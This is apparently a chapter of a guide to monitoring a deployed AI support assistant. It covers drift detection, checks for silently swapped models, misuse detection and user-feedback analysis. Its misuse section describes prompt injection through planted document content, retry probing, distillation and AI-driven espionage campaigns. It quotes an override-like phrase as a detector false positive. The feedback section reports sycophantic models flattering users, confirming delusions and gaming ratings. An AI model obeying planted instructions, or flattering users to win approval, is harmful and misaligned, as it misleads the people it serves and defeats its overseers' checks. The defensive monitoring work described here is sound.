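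Several faults at once can also make the overall figures hard to interpret. The three changes behind the 2026 decline in Claude Code's quality affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation," according to Anthropic.

### Silent changes by a model provider

The largest change to the assistant may come from the model provider rather than the company. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered version names, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed snapshot, and two published a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has offered the general name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has changed the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough information for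 an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a new model like any other software update and require it to pass tests before they adopt it. That works only when a company can choose when to switch. Otherwise, the company has to detect the change afterward.

#### Fixed test prompts

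The company can send the model the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers with those from earlier nights. Each prompt should include a saved copy of the relevant help page, so that the document search can't cause a change in the answers. A question that the model answered correctly for 30 nights and then got wrong three nights in a row is worth investigating, even if the total score has barely changed. A second run through the complete product, with live search and the current system prompt, tests the parts that the first run leaves out.

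Marking answers right or wrong can miss changes in style or format that break other software. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that compares the answers' embeddings instead. It sends a model 800 very short requests at regular intervals and calculates the energy distance between the new embeddings and those from an earlier set of answers. Repeating an ordinary 5% test would give a false alarm about once every 20 checks, so the system combines evidence over time using a method designed for repeated testing.

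The researchers tested the system on a model they ran themselves, changing one thing at a time. It detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy of the model at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, it flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. But when the researchers monitored the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every check of one hosting company's service triggered an alert, while the model developer's own service stayed stable. With alerts that frequent, a customer can see that the service is unstable but not when anything important has changed.

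#### Prompts on the border between two answers

A cheaper method looks for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. If two tokens are nearly tied, however, tiny variations in the computation decide between them, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use this in three steps:

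1. Send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the results with the record.

They tested the method on nine small models they had altered slightly, for instance with a few steps of extra training. It reached an AUROC of 0.9, meaning that a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only the model's text reached 0.61 at that price. The team also monitored 53 commercial services over 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed that in one case the hosting company, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The other seven changes may be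 real but are unconfirmed.

The researchers found usable prompts for this method on at most 78% of 131 services. It fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first visible token then comes too late. It also needs control over temperature, which OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't support when they reason.

Token probabilities, where a provider returns them, allow even more sensitive detection. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare the average log probabilities of a single output token. They could detect one extra step of training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many of the newest commercial models don't provide these probabilities, however, which limits this method as it does confidence scores.

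#### Checking that the model is the one advertised

Comparing a model's answers with its earlier ones can't reveal that it was the wrong model from the start. For open-weight models, a customer can compare a hosting company's answers with those of a copy it runs itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic closely related to energy distance, to compare texts by character or token instead of by meaning. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since the host may have changed a setting or made a mistake.

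A host that swaps the model for only some requests is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of the answers came from another model, this kind of test detected the swap only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. A host could also recognize the test and answer it with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to prevent this, which uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and asks for only one answer to each.

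Honest hosts also differ in temperature, system prompts and other settings, so a fair test has to tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) shows how much this matters. After the researchers adjusted the two earlier tests to tolerate them, neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Their own method scores how surprising each answer is to a copy of the advertised model:

z = Σ (surprise of each token − expected surprise) ÷ √(Σ variance of the surprise)

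It then adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the scores average about zero, which removes differences that affect all answers alike. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3. A few answers this surprising suggest that another model wrote them.

With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But it detected nothing in one test, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model and the answers were longer. This matters because using an older version is an obvious way for a host to save money.

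The support company can't make these comparisons if its model's weights are secret. It can only compare the model with its own past. When it detects a change, it should grade new answers and recheck its confidence scores, since the change may be an improvement. Fixed prompts will also miss many faults that affect a small share of requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, only about six of Stability Monitor's 800 would encounter it, and none would if the test account's requests never reached the faulty servers.

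### When alerts and harm don't coincide

Changes in traffic are often harmless. In December, questions about gift receipts might triple and push the PSI past 0.25 while the assistant answers them all correctly. A reviewer should grade 50 answers from the group that grew before anyone edits a prompt or adds help pages.

Harm that occurs without a visible change is worse. After the returns policy changed in October, the assistant kept giving its September answers about sale items, with the same length, format and confidence, so no test on its output could have detected the problem at any threshold. The company could have found it with a direct check, such as an hourly comparison of the hash of each page in the search index with the hash of the same page on its website.

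Embeddings have a similar weakness. "You have 60 days to return it" and "You have 14 days to return it" differ in one number, so their embeddings are usually very close.

A moving baseline can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week, and the team compares each week with the average of the previous four. The difference will always be about 0.13 points. If graders check 1,750 answers a week, chance alone moves the result by about 0.33 points, so the team will probably never notice the rise. After a year, the error rate would be 4.6%. If the team ran CUSUM against a baseline fixed at 2%, it would get an alert within about three months, when the error rate was roughly 2.6%. It therefore makes sense to keep one baseline that moves with the season and another that changes only when someone decides to change it.

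Sometimes a team dismisses an alert because it expected the metric to move. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. An alert on answer length would only have shown that the instruction was working. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found that performance fell by 3% on one of them, and removed the instruction.

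### Alert fatigue

With 13 false alarms a day and two real faults a month, fewer than 1% of alerts would be worth acting on. Engineers would soon start closing alerts unread, including those for the two real faults. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's generative-AI monitors had a higher share of false alarms than its other monitors, and that Microsoft had adapted many of them from tools built for ordinary software.

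Even when an alert is correct, some teams don't know what to do with it. One participant told Rao and colleagues that it was "unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected." Each alert should therefore come with a named owner, a first step and enough detail to begin. Chen and colleagues reproduce a good example from Microsoft, which names the affected service and region, links to a troubleshooting guide and counts the failures by type, including six caused by expired passwords that one program used to sign in to another.

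The support company could send an alert to someone's phone only for faults that hurt customers immediately, such as a failing order lookup or broken refund forms. Changes in answer length or topic can go into a list that an engineer reads each morning, with alerts that began in the same hour grouped together. Similarly, the OWASP draft's strictest level requires sudden, unexplained changes in behavior to go to the security team, but not gradual drift.

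The team should also record what happened after each alert. If an alert has fired 40 times in three months and nobody has needed to act, the team should change its threshold or delete it. Before changing the threshold, the team should test the new one on logs from past incidents to check that the alert would still have caught the real faults.

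## Detecting misuse and attacks from usage patterns

People who abuse the product change their methods when a filter blocks them, so a detection rate measured last month may be higher than today's rate, even if the product hasn't changed.

The team also has to look beyond single requests, because misuse may be visible only across a whole session, a day of one account's activity, or a campaign (coordinated activity by many accounts). Random samples are of little use because attacks are rare.

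### What each signal suggests

When someone uses one account to ask for another customer's address nine times in different words, they are probably looking for a wording that won't be refused. OWASP says many attacks depend on experimenting like this. But a customer who can't get a refund may also try nine times, so the team should count refusals by reason. Nine refusals for privacy are much more worrying than nine for an expired return period.

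A sudden rise in one account's token use can mean that someone is trying to run up the company's bill, a script is sending the requests, or an agent is stuck in a loop. The support request logged earlier used about 4,400 tokens. A customer who asks three such questions uses about 13,000 tokens, while an account that uses 2 million in a night has used as many as about 450 such requests would.

Someone can copy a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Each request may be harmless, but together they look unusual. A customer asks about her own order and stops when she has an answer, whereas a person collecting training data is more likely to cover many subjects evenly, reuse the same template and never ask a follow-up question. For the support assistant, a useful measure is the share of an account's questions that are about the account's own orders.

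If the same person spreads this work over 500 accounts, each account may look normal. But the accounts may share a payment card, have been created in the same hour or send requests with the same timing. OWASP therefore recommends a cap on total use as well as limits for each account. Shared features don't prove misuse, since 30 employees in one office may also share a payment card and an internet connection.

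Stolen or resold access often shows up as an account whose country, language and topics all change overnight, or one that several people seem to be using at once. Theft of the company's own key to the model provider is harder to notice, because the thief's requests bypass the assistant and never reach its log, but they do appear on the provider's bill. If the log adds up to 220 million tokens a day and the provider charges for 260 million, the company should find out what else is using the key, though it may only be a forgotten test program.

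Sometimes the attack is in content the model reads, such as an uploaded receipt or a web page, which can contain instructions addressed to the model. Microsoft describes an email agent that an attacker influences through such content, so that it forwards sensitive documents to people who shouldn't have them. The system reports no failures or errors. The account involved may belong to an innocent employee, so suspending it wouldn't remove the cause.

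When an attack comes from text planted in a document, the team has to trace that document. OWASP recommends logging every time someone adds, changes or deletes a document in the search index, and who did it. A change made directly in the database won't appear in the logs of the program that normally loads documents, so the database needs its own audit log. With these records and the hashes of retrieved passages, the team can find out who planted the text and which other requests it reached.

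An agent's tool calls can also reveal an attack. OWASP's warning signs include an agent whose requests the system keeps denying, agents that suddenly communicate for the first time, and several agents that each approve part of something none of them could approve alone. OWASP also suggests planting decoys. For example, the support company could create a fake order that belongs to no customer. Nobody has a legitimate reason to look it up, so even one lookup deserves an investigation.

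### Two campaigns that Anthropic found

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the clues included synchronized traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic responded with new detectors, stricter checks on new accounts and warnings to other AI companies.

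An earlier report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. At the peak, its software made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the organizations affected.

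These figures don't show how long either campaign had run before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic is also reporting on its own monitoring, and its figures can't include campaigns that the monitoring missed.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the support company installs a detector that flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. On a day with 10 attacks in 50,000 requests, it flags 9.9 attacks on average and about 500 of the 49,990 harmless requests. Only about 2% of those 510 alerts are attacks.

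Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detection software. Under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits such software, and the rate it needs may be unattainably low. For half of the support company's alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless request in 5,000. A detector that caught only 70% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 57 alerts a day, 12% of them real. Many teams would find it more useful than the first detector, even though it would miss three attacks a day instead of almost none.

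A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose this check runs only on flagged requests, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless requests. Alternatively, the team can group flags by account. Suppose 10,000 accounts send five requests each, and two of them send all 10 attacks. The table compares these options, assuming that false flags are independent.

| What reviewers receive | Items per day | Real | Precision |
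|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 510 | 9.9 | 2% |
| Flagged requests that a second check confirms | 34 | 8.9 | 26% |
| Accounts with at least two flags | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Accounts with at least three flags | 2.1 | 2 | 95% |

Grouping works so well here because an honest account has only about one chance in 100,000 of getting three false flags in a day.

In practice, though, false flags are rarely independent. "Please ignore our previous email" is ordinary business English, but it resembles an attempt to override the assistant's instructions. If 20 customers regularly paste in such emails and the detector flags half of their messages, about ten of those customers will reach three flags on a typical day, and precision will fall from 95% to 17%. A reviewer can clear these customers once instead of every day, but a permanent exemption would help anyone who later stole one of their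 accounts.

A judge model used as the second check may also misinterpret the phrase if it reads the same message. If it wrongly confirms half of the harmless requests, precision is only about 3%. The second check works better if it uses different information, such as whether the assistant then tried to open someone else's order. Grouping by account also misses ten attacks from ten different accounts, unless the team can link them through something like a payment card.

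### Matching the response to the evidence

Blocking every account with a flagged request would lock out nearly 500 honest customers a day, but ignoring the flags would make the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. OWASP recommends choosing the response based on how certain the detection is, the kind of threat and how much harm it could do. For the support assistant, one flag might justify slower replies and closer monitoring, while three could pause refunds until a person has looked at the account. A lookup of the decoy order could end the session at once.

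An agent may continue to act while people investigate. OWASP therefore recommends controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its access to the payment system. Where agents act too fast for people to review, it suggests considering automated defenders, but warns that attackers can target these too. The team should also suspend routine deletion of the relevant logs, which may otherwise be gone after 30 days.

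### What AISVS requires

The current stable version of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*, AISVS 1.0, covers abuse detection in its chapter on monitoring. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, the March 2026 draft of that chapter, had ten requirements on the subject:

| Level | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect known attack patterns; connect to the company's existing security monitoring software |
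| 2 | Detect unusual conversations, excessive retries and systematic probing; add rules for coordinated attacks and model copying; track token use per user and session; alert the security team in real time; attach details such as the model and filter decisions |
| 3 | Analyze whole conversations; look for malware that communicates through the model; be able to block users and isolate compromised models automatically |

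As with the logging rules, the released requirements may differ from these ten. By June 2026, at least two were no longer in the section. That month, Komenda added a requirement about which details to record with a model-copying alert.

The draft requires analysis of whole conversations to catch attacks in which no single message is openly malicious. For example, someone might start by asking about their own order, then request slightly more information about other customers in each message. A program can give every message a suspicion score and add up the excess over the normal level, much as CUSUM does for a metric. If ordinary messages average 0.1 and five in a row score 0.3, each is well below a single-message limit of 0.8, but the excess adds up to 1.0. A judge model that rereads the conversation every few messages can also detect the shift toward other customers' information, but this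 takes more computation.

The software can analyze a conversation while it is open and log only the score, so the company doesn't have to store the text. This would also fit the draft's restriction on keeping full text.

An ordinary support assistant doesn't need to meet level 3. But if it can issue refunds, the company should probably still analyze whole conversations, because the money gives people a reason to keep trying to misuse it.

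### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine software written for security testing with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. They exploit old weaknesses, but the agents search faster and more thoroughly than people do. The warning covers organizations in general, but it also applies to AI products, since the NCSC says agents can find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes.

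For now these tools are noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. Usage monitoring depends heavily on that noise, and a patient person who makes a few plausible requests a day leaves much less evidence. The content of a request may not reveal misuse either, because an engineer fixing a software vulnerability and someone planning to exploit it can ask the same question.

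A legitimate researcher who tests the assistant for security flaws will produce repeated refusals, retries and systematic questions, just as an attacker would. The company can register testers in advance and let people appeal a suspension. But special status also attracts attackers. Anthropic found that the fraudulent accounts in its 2026 case often came through programs for schools, security researchers and startups.

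Detection can be worthwhile even when it misses many attacks, because several layers of checks make an attack harder to carry out. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 attempts to find a request that works. With a limit of 50 requests a day, that takes one account 40 days. If each attempt has a 2% chance of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag in the first 100 attempts is 87%. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to be flagged or missed together. OWASP recommends rate limits because they slow attackers down and give the team time to respond. It also recommends giving users less detail about the model's confidence, because many attacks rely on that detail.

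AI agents weaken this argument because they can keep trying with little effort. Martin quotes the NCSC's description of an attacker that "never gets tired of asking." Even so, a limit of 50 requests a day delays a program as much as it delays a person, and opening more accounts to get around the limit creates another pattern for the team to detect.

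## Collecting user feedback and reading it correctly

Retries and refusals can expose an attacker, but when they come from ordinary customers, they often mean that an answer was wrong or unhelpful. Customers also know things that no log contains. The woman who read that she had 60 days to return a sale jacket learned that this was wrong when the company refused to take it back, and her complaint was the first sign of the error.

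### The channels

| Channel | What the team learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs up or down) | Whether someone liked an answer, but not why | Most customers never click |
| Written report | What the customer thinks went wrong | Takes effort, so there are few |
| Support ticket | What the mistake cost the customer | Arrives late, and staff may not connect it with the assistant |
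| Public complaint | A failure strange or costly enough to post about | Often has no account name or request ID |
| Behavior in the chat | Where a customer struggled | Usually has a harmless explanation too |

Tickets that involve the assistant are easy to miss. Staff would naturally file the jacket complaint under "returns", where nobody who works on the assistant would see it. Adding a question to the ticket form about whether the customer got the information from the assistant would fix this.

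Users also give feedback through their behavior in the chat, such as rephrasing a question, regenerating an answer, correcting the assistant or leaving. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) adds interruptions, angry language, and replies that begin with "no" or "I said". Leaving is the hardest to interpret, because a customer who got what she needed and one who gave up both close the window. If a customer phones about the same order an hour later, she probably gave up, so it's worth comparing chat logs with phone and email records.

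### Linking a report to its trace

A rating button can send the request ID automatically, and a transfer to a human agent can pass on the session code. Public complaints are harder to trace to a logged conversation because they often consist of a screenshot. If the chat window displays a short conversation code, the screenshot will usually include it. Otherwise, staff have to search the stored text for the wording in the screenshot, which works only until the company deletes that text.

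When a customer rates an answer, the team should save the whole conversation, because she may press thumbs down on the third answer after realizing that the first was wrong. The software should exempt the conversation from the 30-day deletion as soon as the feedback arrives, because it can take weeks for someone to read it.

### Finding dissatisfaction in the text

Users rarely rate answers, but they more often react to them in their next message. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns. A language model that judged the tone of each follow-up message classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, which gave the team more than 13 times as many signals as the ratings did. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers 75% of the time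 overall and 85% for negative messages.

Many early mistakes came from pasted error messages, which sound negative but don't reflect the developer's mood. Nam and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to pick out the words the developer had written. A support assistant would need the same step for customers who paste in a courier's "delivery failed" notice.

Other studies report much lower accuracy. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) went through about 100 public chatbot conversations and marked by hand each user message that gave feedback on the previous answer, for example by rephrasing the request or pointing out a mistake. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of these messages, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback.

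In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, using 824 messages from people who had themselves marked which ChatGPT answers dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer, so random guessing would score 17.8% on average precision across all thresholds. GPT-5.1 scored 26%, and the best method scored about 33%. A small model that read only ChatGPT's answer reached 32%, so the users' replies added little.

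The gap between 85% and 33% is partly due to different measures, but the two studies also used different ground truth. Nam and colleagues compared the software's reading of a message with another person's, while Saito and colleagues compared it with how the writer felt, which people often don't show in their next message. Software can therefore be good at detecting complaints and still miss most unhappy users.

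Comparing a message with the same person's previous one sometimes helps. One user asked for a shop's Instagram bio and then wrote only "SHORTER". The word is ambiguous on its own, but after a full request it suggests that the answer was too long. Adding the previous message raised the score of one method that looks for unusual messages from 20% to 33%. Adding ChatGPT's answer instead made GPT-5.1 perform worse, apparently because the model misclassified ordinary changes of subject as annoyance.

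Even an imperfect signal is useful if it is frequent. Suppose 7% of the support assistant's 50,000 daily questions sound negative. That is 3,500 messages, too many to read but enough to compare slices. A server that handles 400 questions a day would normally produce 28 negative messages, give or take about five, so a rise to 56 would stand out. At the rates assumed below, the same server would get only about one thumbs-down a day.

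### Who gives feedback, and who doesn't

A participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would answer them. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't report problems when reporting is too much work or when they don't know they can.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 ratings of Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs up, which suggests that satisfied people do respond. Disappointed people may still be more likely to rate. For example, if 5% of answers disappoint people but 20% of ratings are negative, a disappointed person is almost five times as likely to rate as a satisfied one. In the text of conversations, complaints outnumber praise, by seven to one at Google. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because people have to complain to get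 a better answer but have no such reason to praise a good one.

The largest gap in user feedback comes from errors that users don't notice. A customer will soon find out if the assistant gives the wrong location for her parcel. But if it wrongly tells her that she can't return an item, she may keep it and never learn that she lost money.

#### Why a doubling of errors barely shows

Suppose customers notice 30% of the assistant's 1,000 serious errors and give a thumbs-down to 5% of those they notice. Suppose they also give a thumbs-down to 0.3% of the 49,000 good answers, perhaps because they disliked the policy or pressed the wrong button.

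| | Normal day | Errors double |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-down on wrong answers | 15 | 30 |
| Thumbs-down on good answers | 147 | 144 |
| Total | 162 | 174 |

The daily total rises by 12, but chance alone moves it by about 13 from day to day (the square root of 162). A manager watching it would see nothing unusual while an extra 1,000 customers a day got seriously wrong answers.

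A doubling of errors would also be hard to detect at feedback rates measured in real products. If people rated 0.6% of answers, as at Google, and about 20% of ratings were negative, as for Claude, the company would get about 60 thumbs-downs a day. With the same mix of good and wrong answers, doubling the errors would raise this to about 64, and that increase is smaller than the chance variation of about eight. These rates come from a coding tool and a general chatbot, so the company should replace them with its own as soon as it can.

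Adding up the counts over time makes the change easier to detect. A week's total would rise by 84, with chance variation of about 34. A CUSUM test on the daily counts would usually detect the change in a week and a half. But moving the rating button or raising delivery prices could produce the same increase.

Reading the answers that got a thumbs-down works better. At three minutes each, 162 answers take about eight hours. On a normal day the reviewer would confirm about 15 serious errors, give or take about four by chance, so a jump to 30 would be obvious the same day. The jump is hard to see in the total number of thumbs-down ratings only because nine out of ten of them are on good answers.

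The company can also measure what share of errors customers notice. Graders already look for serious errors in random samples of whole conversations. If they record whether the customer objected later in the conversation, the company can replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure. This figure will be low, because some customers notice an error only after the chat has ended.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

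The best-known misreading of user feedback involved GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in detail.

OpenAI was preparing an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, and the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

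Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

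OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

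In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It didn't publish separate tests of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good.

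Approval isn't the same as quality, and this would be true even if OpenAI had never trained on ratings. The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the model, but OpenAI mistakenly treated this as evidence that the model was good. A signal also becomes a worse detector of failures once a company optimizes for it. OpenAI had added ratings to the training and then used ratings to help decide whether the result was safe to release.

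### When people approve of harmful answers

Sharma and colleagues studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. They used Clio to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out some of the conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

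Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which included Claude confirming a delusion or making up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to a partner, and people appeared to send them unchanged.

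The researchers then graded the 563,612 rated conversations in the same way. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had visibly adopted a false belief, often without realizing it. The share was below average when people had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these people expressed regret in the conversation, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The ratings therefore reflected harm mainly when people had recognized it.

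This evidence is observational, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments come closer to showing that. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Yet participants in two of these experiments rated the sycophantic model's answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

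Praise can also mean that the model has done something it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing.

A support assistant has less influence over people's lives, but its ratings have the same bias. A customer who bought a jacket three weeks ago might well give a thumbs-up to the wrong answer, that they have 60 days to return it, and a thumbs-down to the correct answer, 14 days.

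### When training spoils the signal

OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That makes thumbs-downs a useful warning as long as the model can reduce them only by making fewer mistakes. Once training rewards good ratings, the model can also reduce them by making its mistakes more pleasant to read, so a lower count could reflect either change. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it as a target. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring.

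An experiment at Meta shows the process more clearly than the GPT-4o case because the researchers changed only one thing. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, and its predictions correlated closely (0.95) with how often each version received them.

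They then trained three otherwise identical chatbots, weighting predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3. The answers became bubblier, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also led the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

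Behavioral signals can mislead in the same way. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signals such as whether a person replied or how long the conversation lasted to choose a chatbot's messages. The chosen messages tended to be more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because provoking people is an easy way to get a reply.

The support company can make this mistake without training a model. If it tries 20 versions of the system prompt and keeps the one with the fewest thumbs-downs, it is optimizing for ratings, and the version it keeps may just produce the most apologetic answers. It should also compare the versions on a graded sample, and avoid setting the team a target for ratings if it wants them to remain a useful warning.

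### Finding failures nobody thought to measure

The main advantage of user feedback is that it can reveal problems the team didn't know to look for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but people who used the model could still describe what bothered them. Users were also the first to report several of the faults in Claude that Anthropic later explained.

Feedback can also contain information that models lack. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve flawed answers with and without a user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real chats, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

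Those figures are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real chats it agreed poorly with a human reviewer (kappa 0.24). The researchers also planted known errors in 500 good answers, four ways each, and simulated the complaints. Agreement was much better in this test (kappa 0.81), and complaints still helped, raising Gemini's rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

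The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on a complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a judge model to choose the better revision without seeing the complaint. For Gemini's revisions, it chose the fixed one in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real chats. For Qwen's, it did so in 81% and 54%. A team that relied on such a judge might conclude that complaints were useless, when the judge had missed the same problems as the model.

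Rao and colleagues describe the feedback loop between people and AI systems as under-researched, and one participant thought teams should study their usage data more closely. The support company could start by spending an hour a week reading complaints that fit no existing category. Three customers who mention the same odd behavior won't noticeably change any metric, but they may be describing a fault that affects thousands.

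### Turning reports into tests

A complaint about one answer can prevent many others if the team turns it into a test. For each report, the team should:

1. Check the answer against ground truth, since many complaints are about correct answers.
2. Decide whether the problem would affect other customers.
3. Save the question and the conditions that produced the answer, without personal details.
4. Write down what a correct answer must contain.
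5. Run the test on the faulty version, where it should fail, and then on the repaired one.

The second step removes many reports. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and the rest as personal. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications checked. A personal complaint might come from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions that it has to be vegan. A test that required vegan recipes for everyone would make the product worse.

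The test conditions matter just as much. In the jacket case, the model accurately copied an outdated page. If the team saved the question with the current policy page, the faulty version would pass the test, because the model would copy that page accurately too. The test has to run through the live document search to reproduce the failure. Since answers vary, the team should also run it several times with different wording, such as "Can I send this back?"

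If a judge model grades the test, its instructions should include the substance of the user's complaint. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, the judge given the user's objection was far more reliable on planted errors than the one that had to work out which answer was better. A judge can answer "Does the answer give the sale-item limit from the current policy?" much more easily than "Is this a good answer?"

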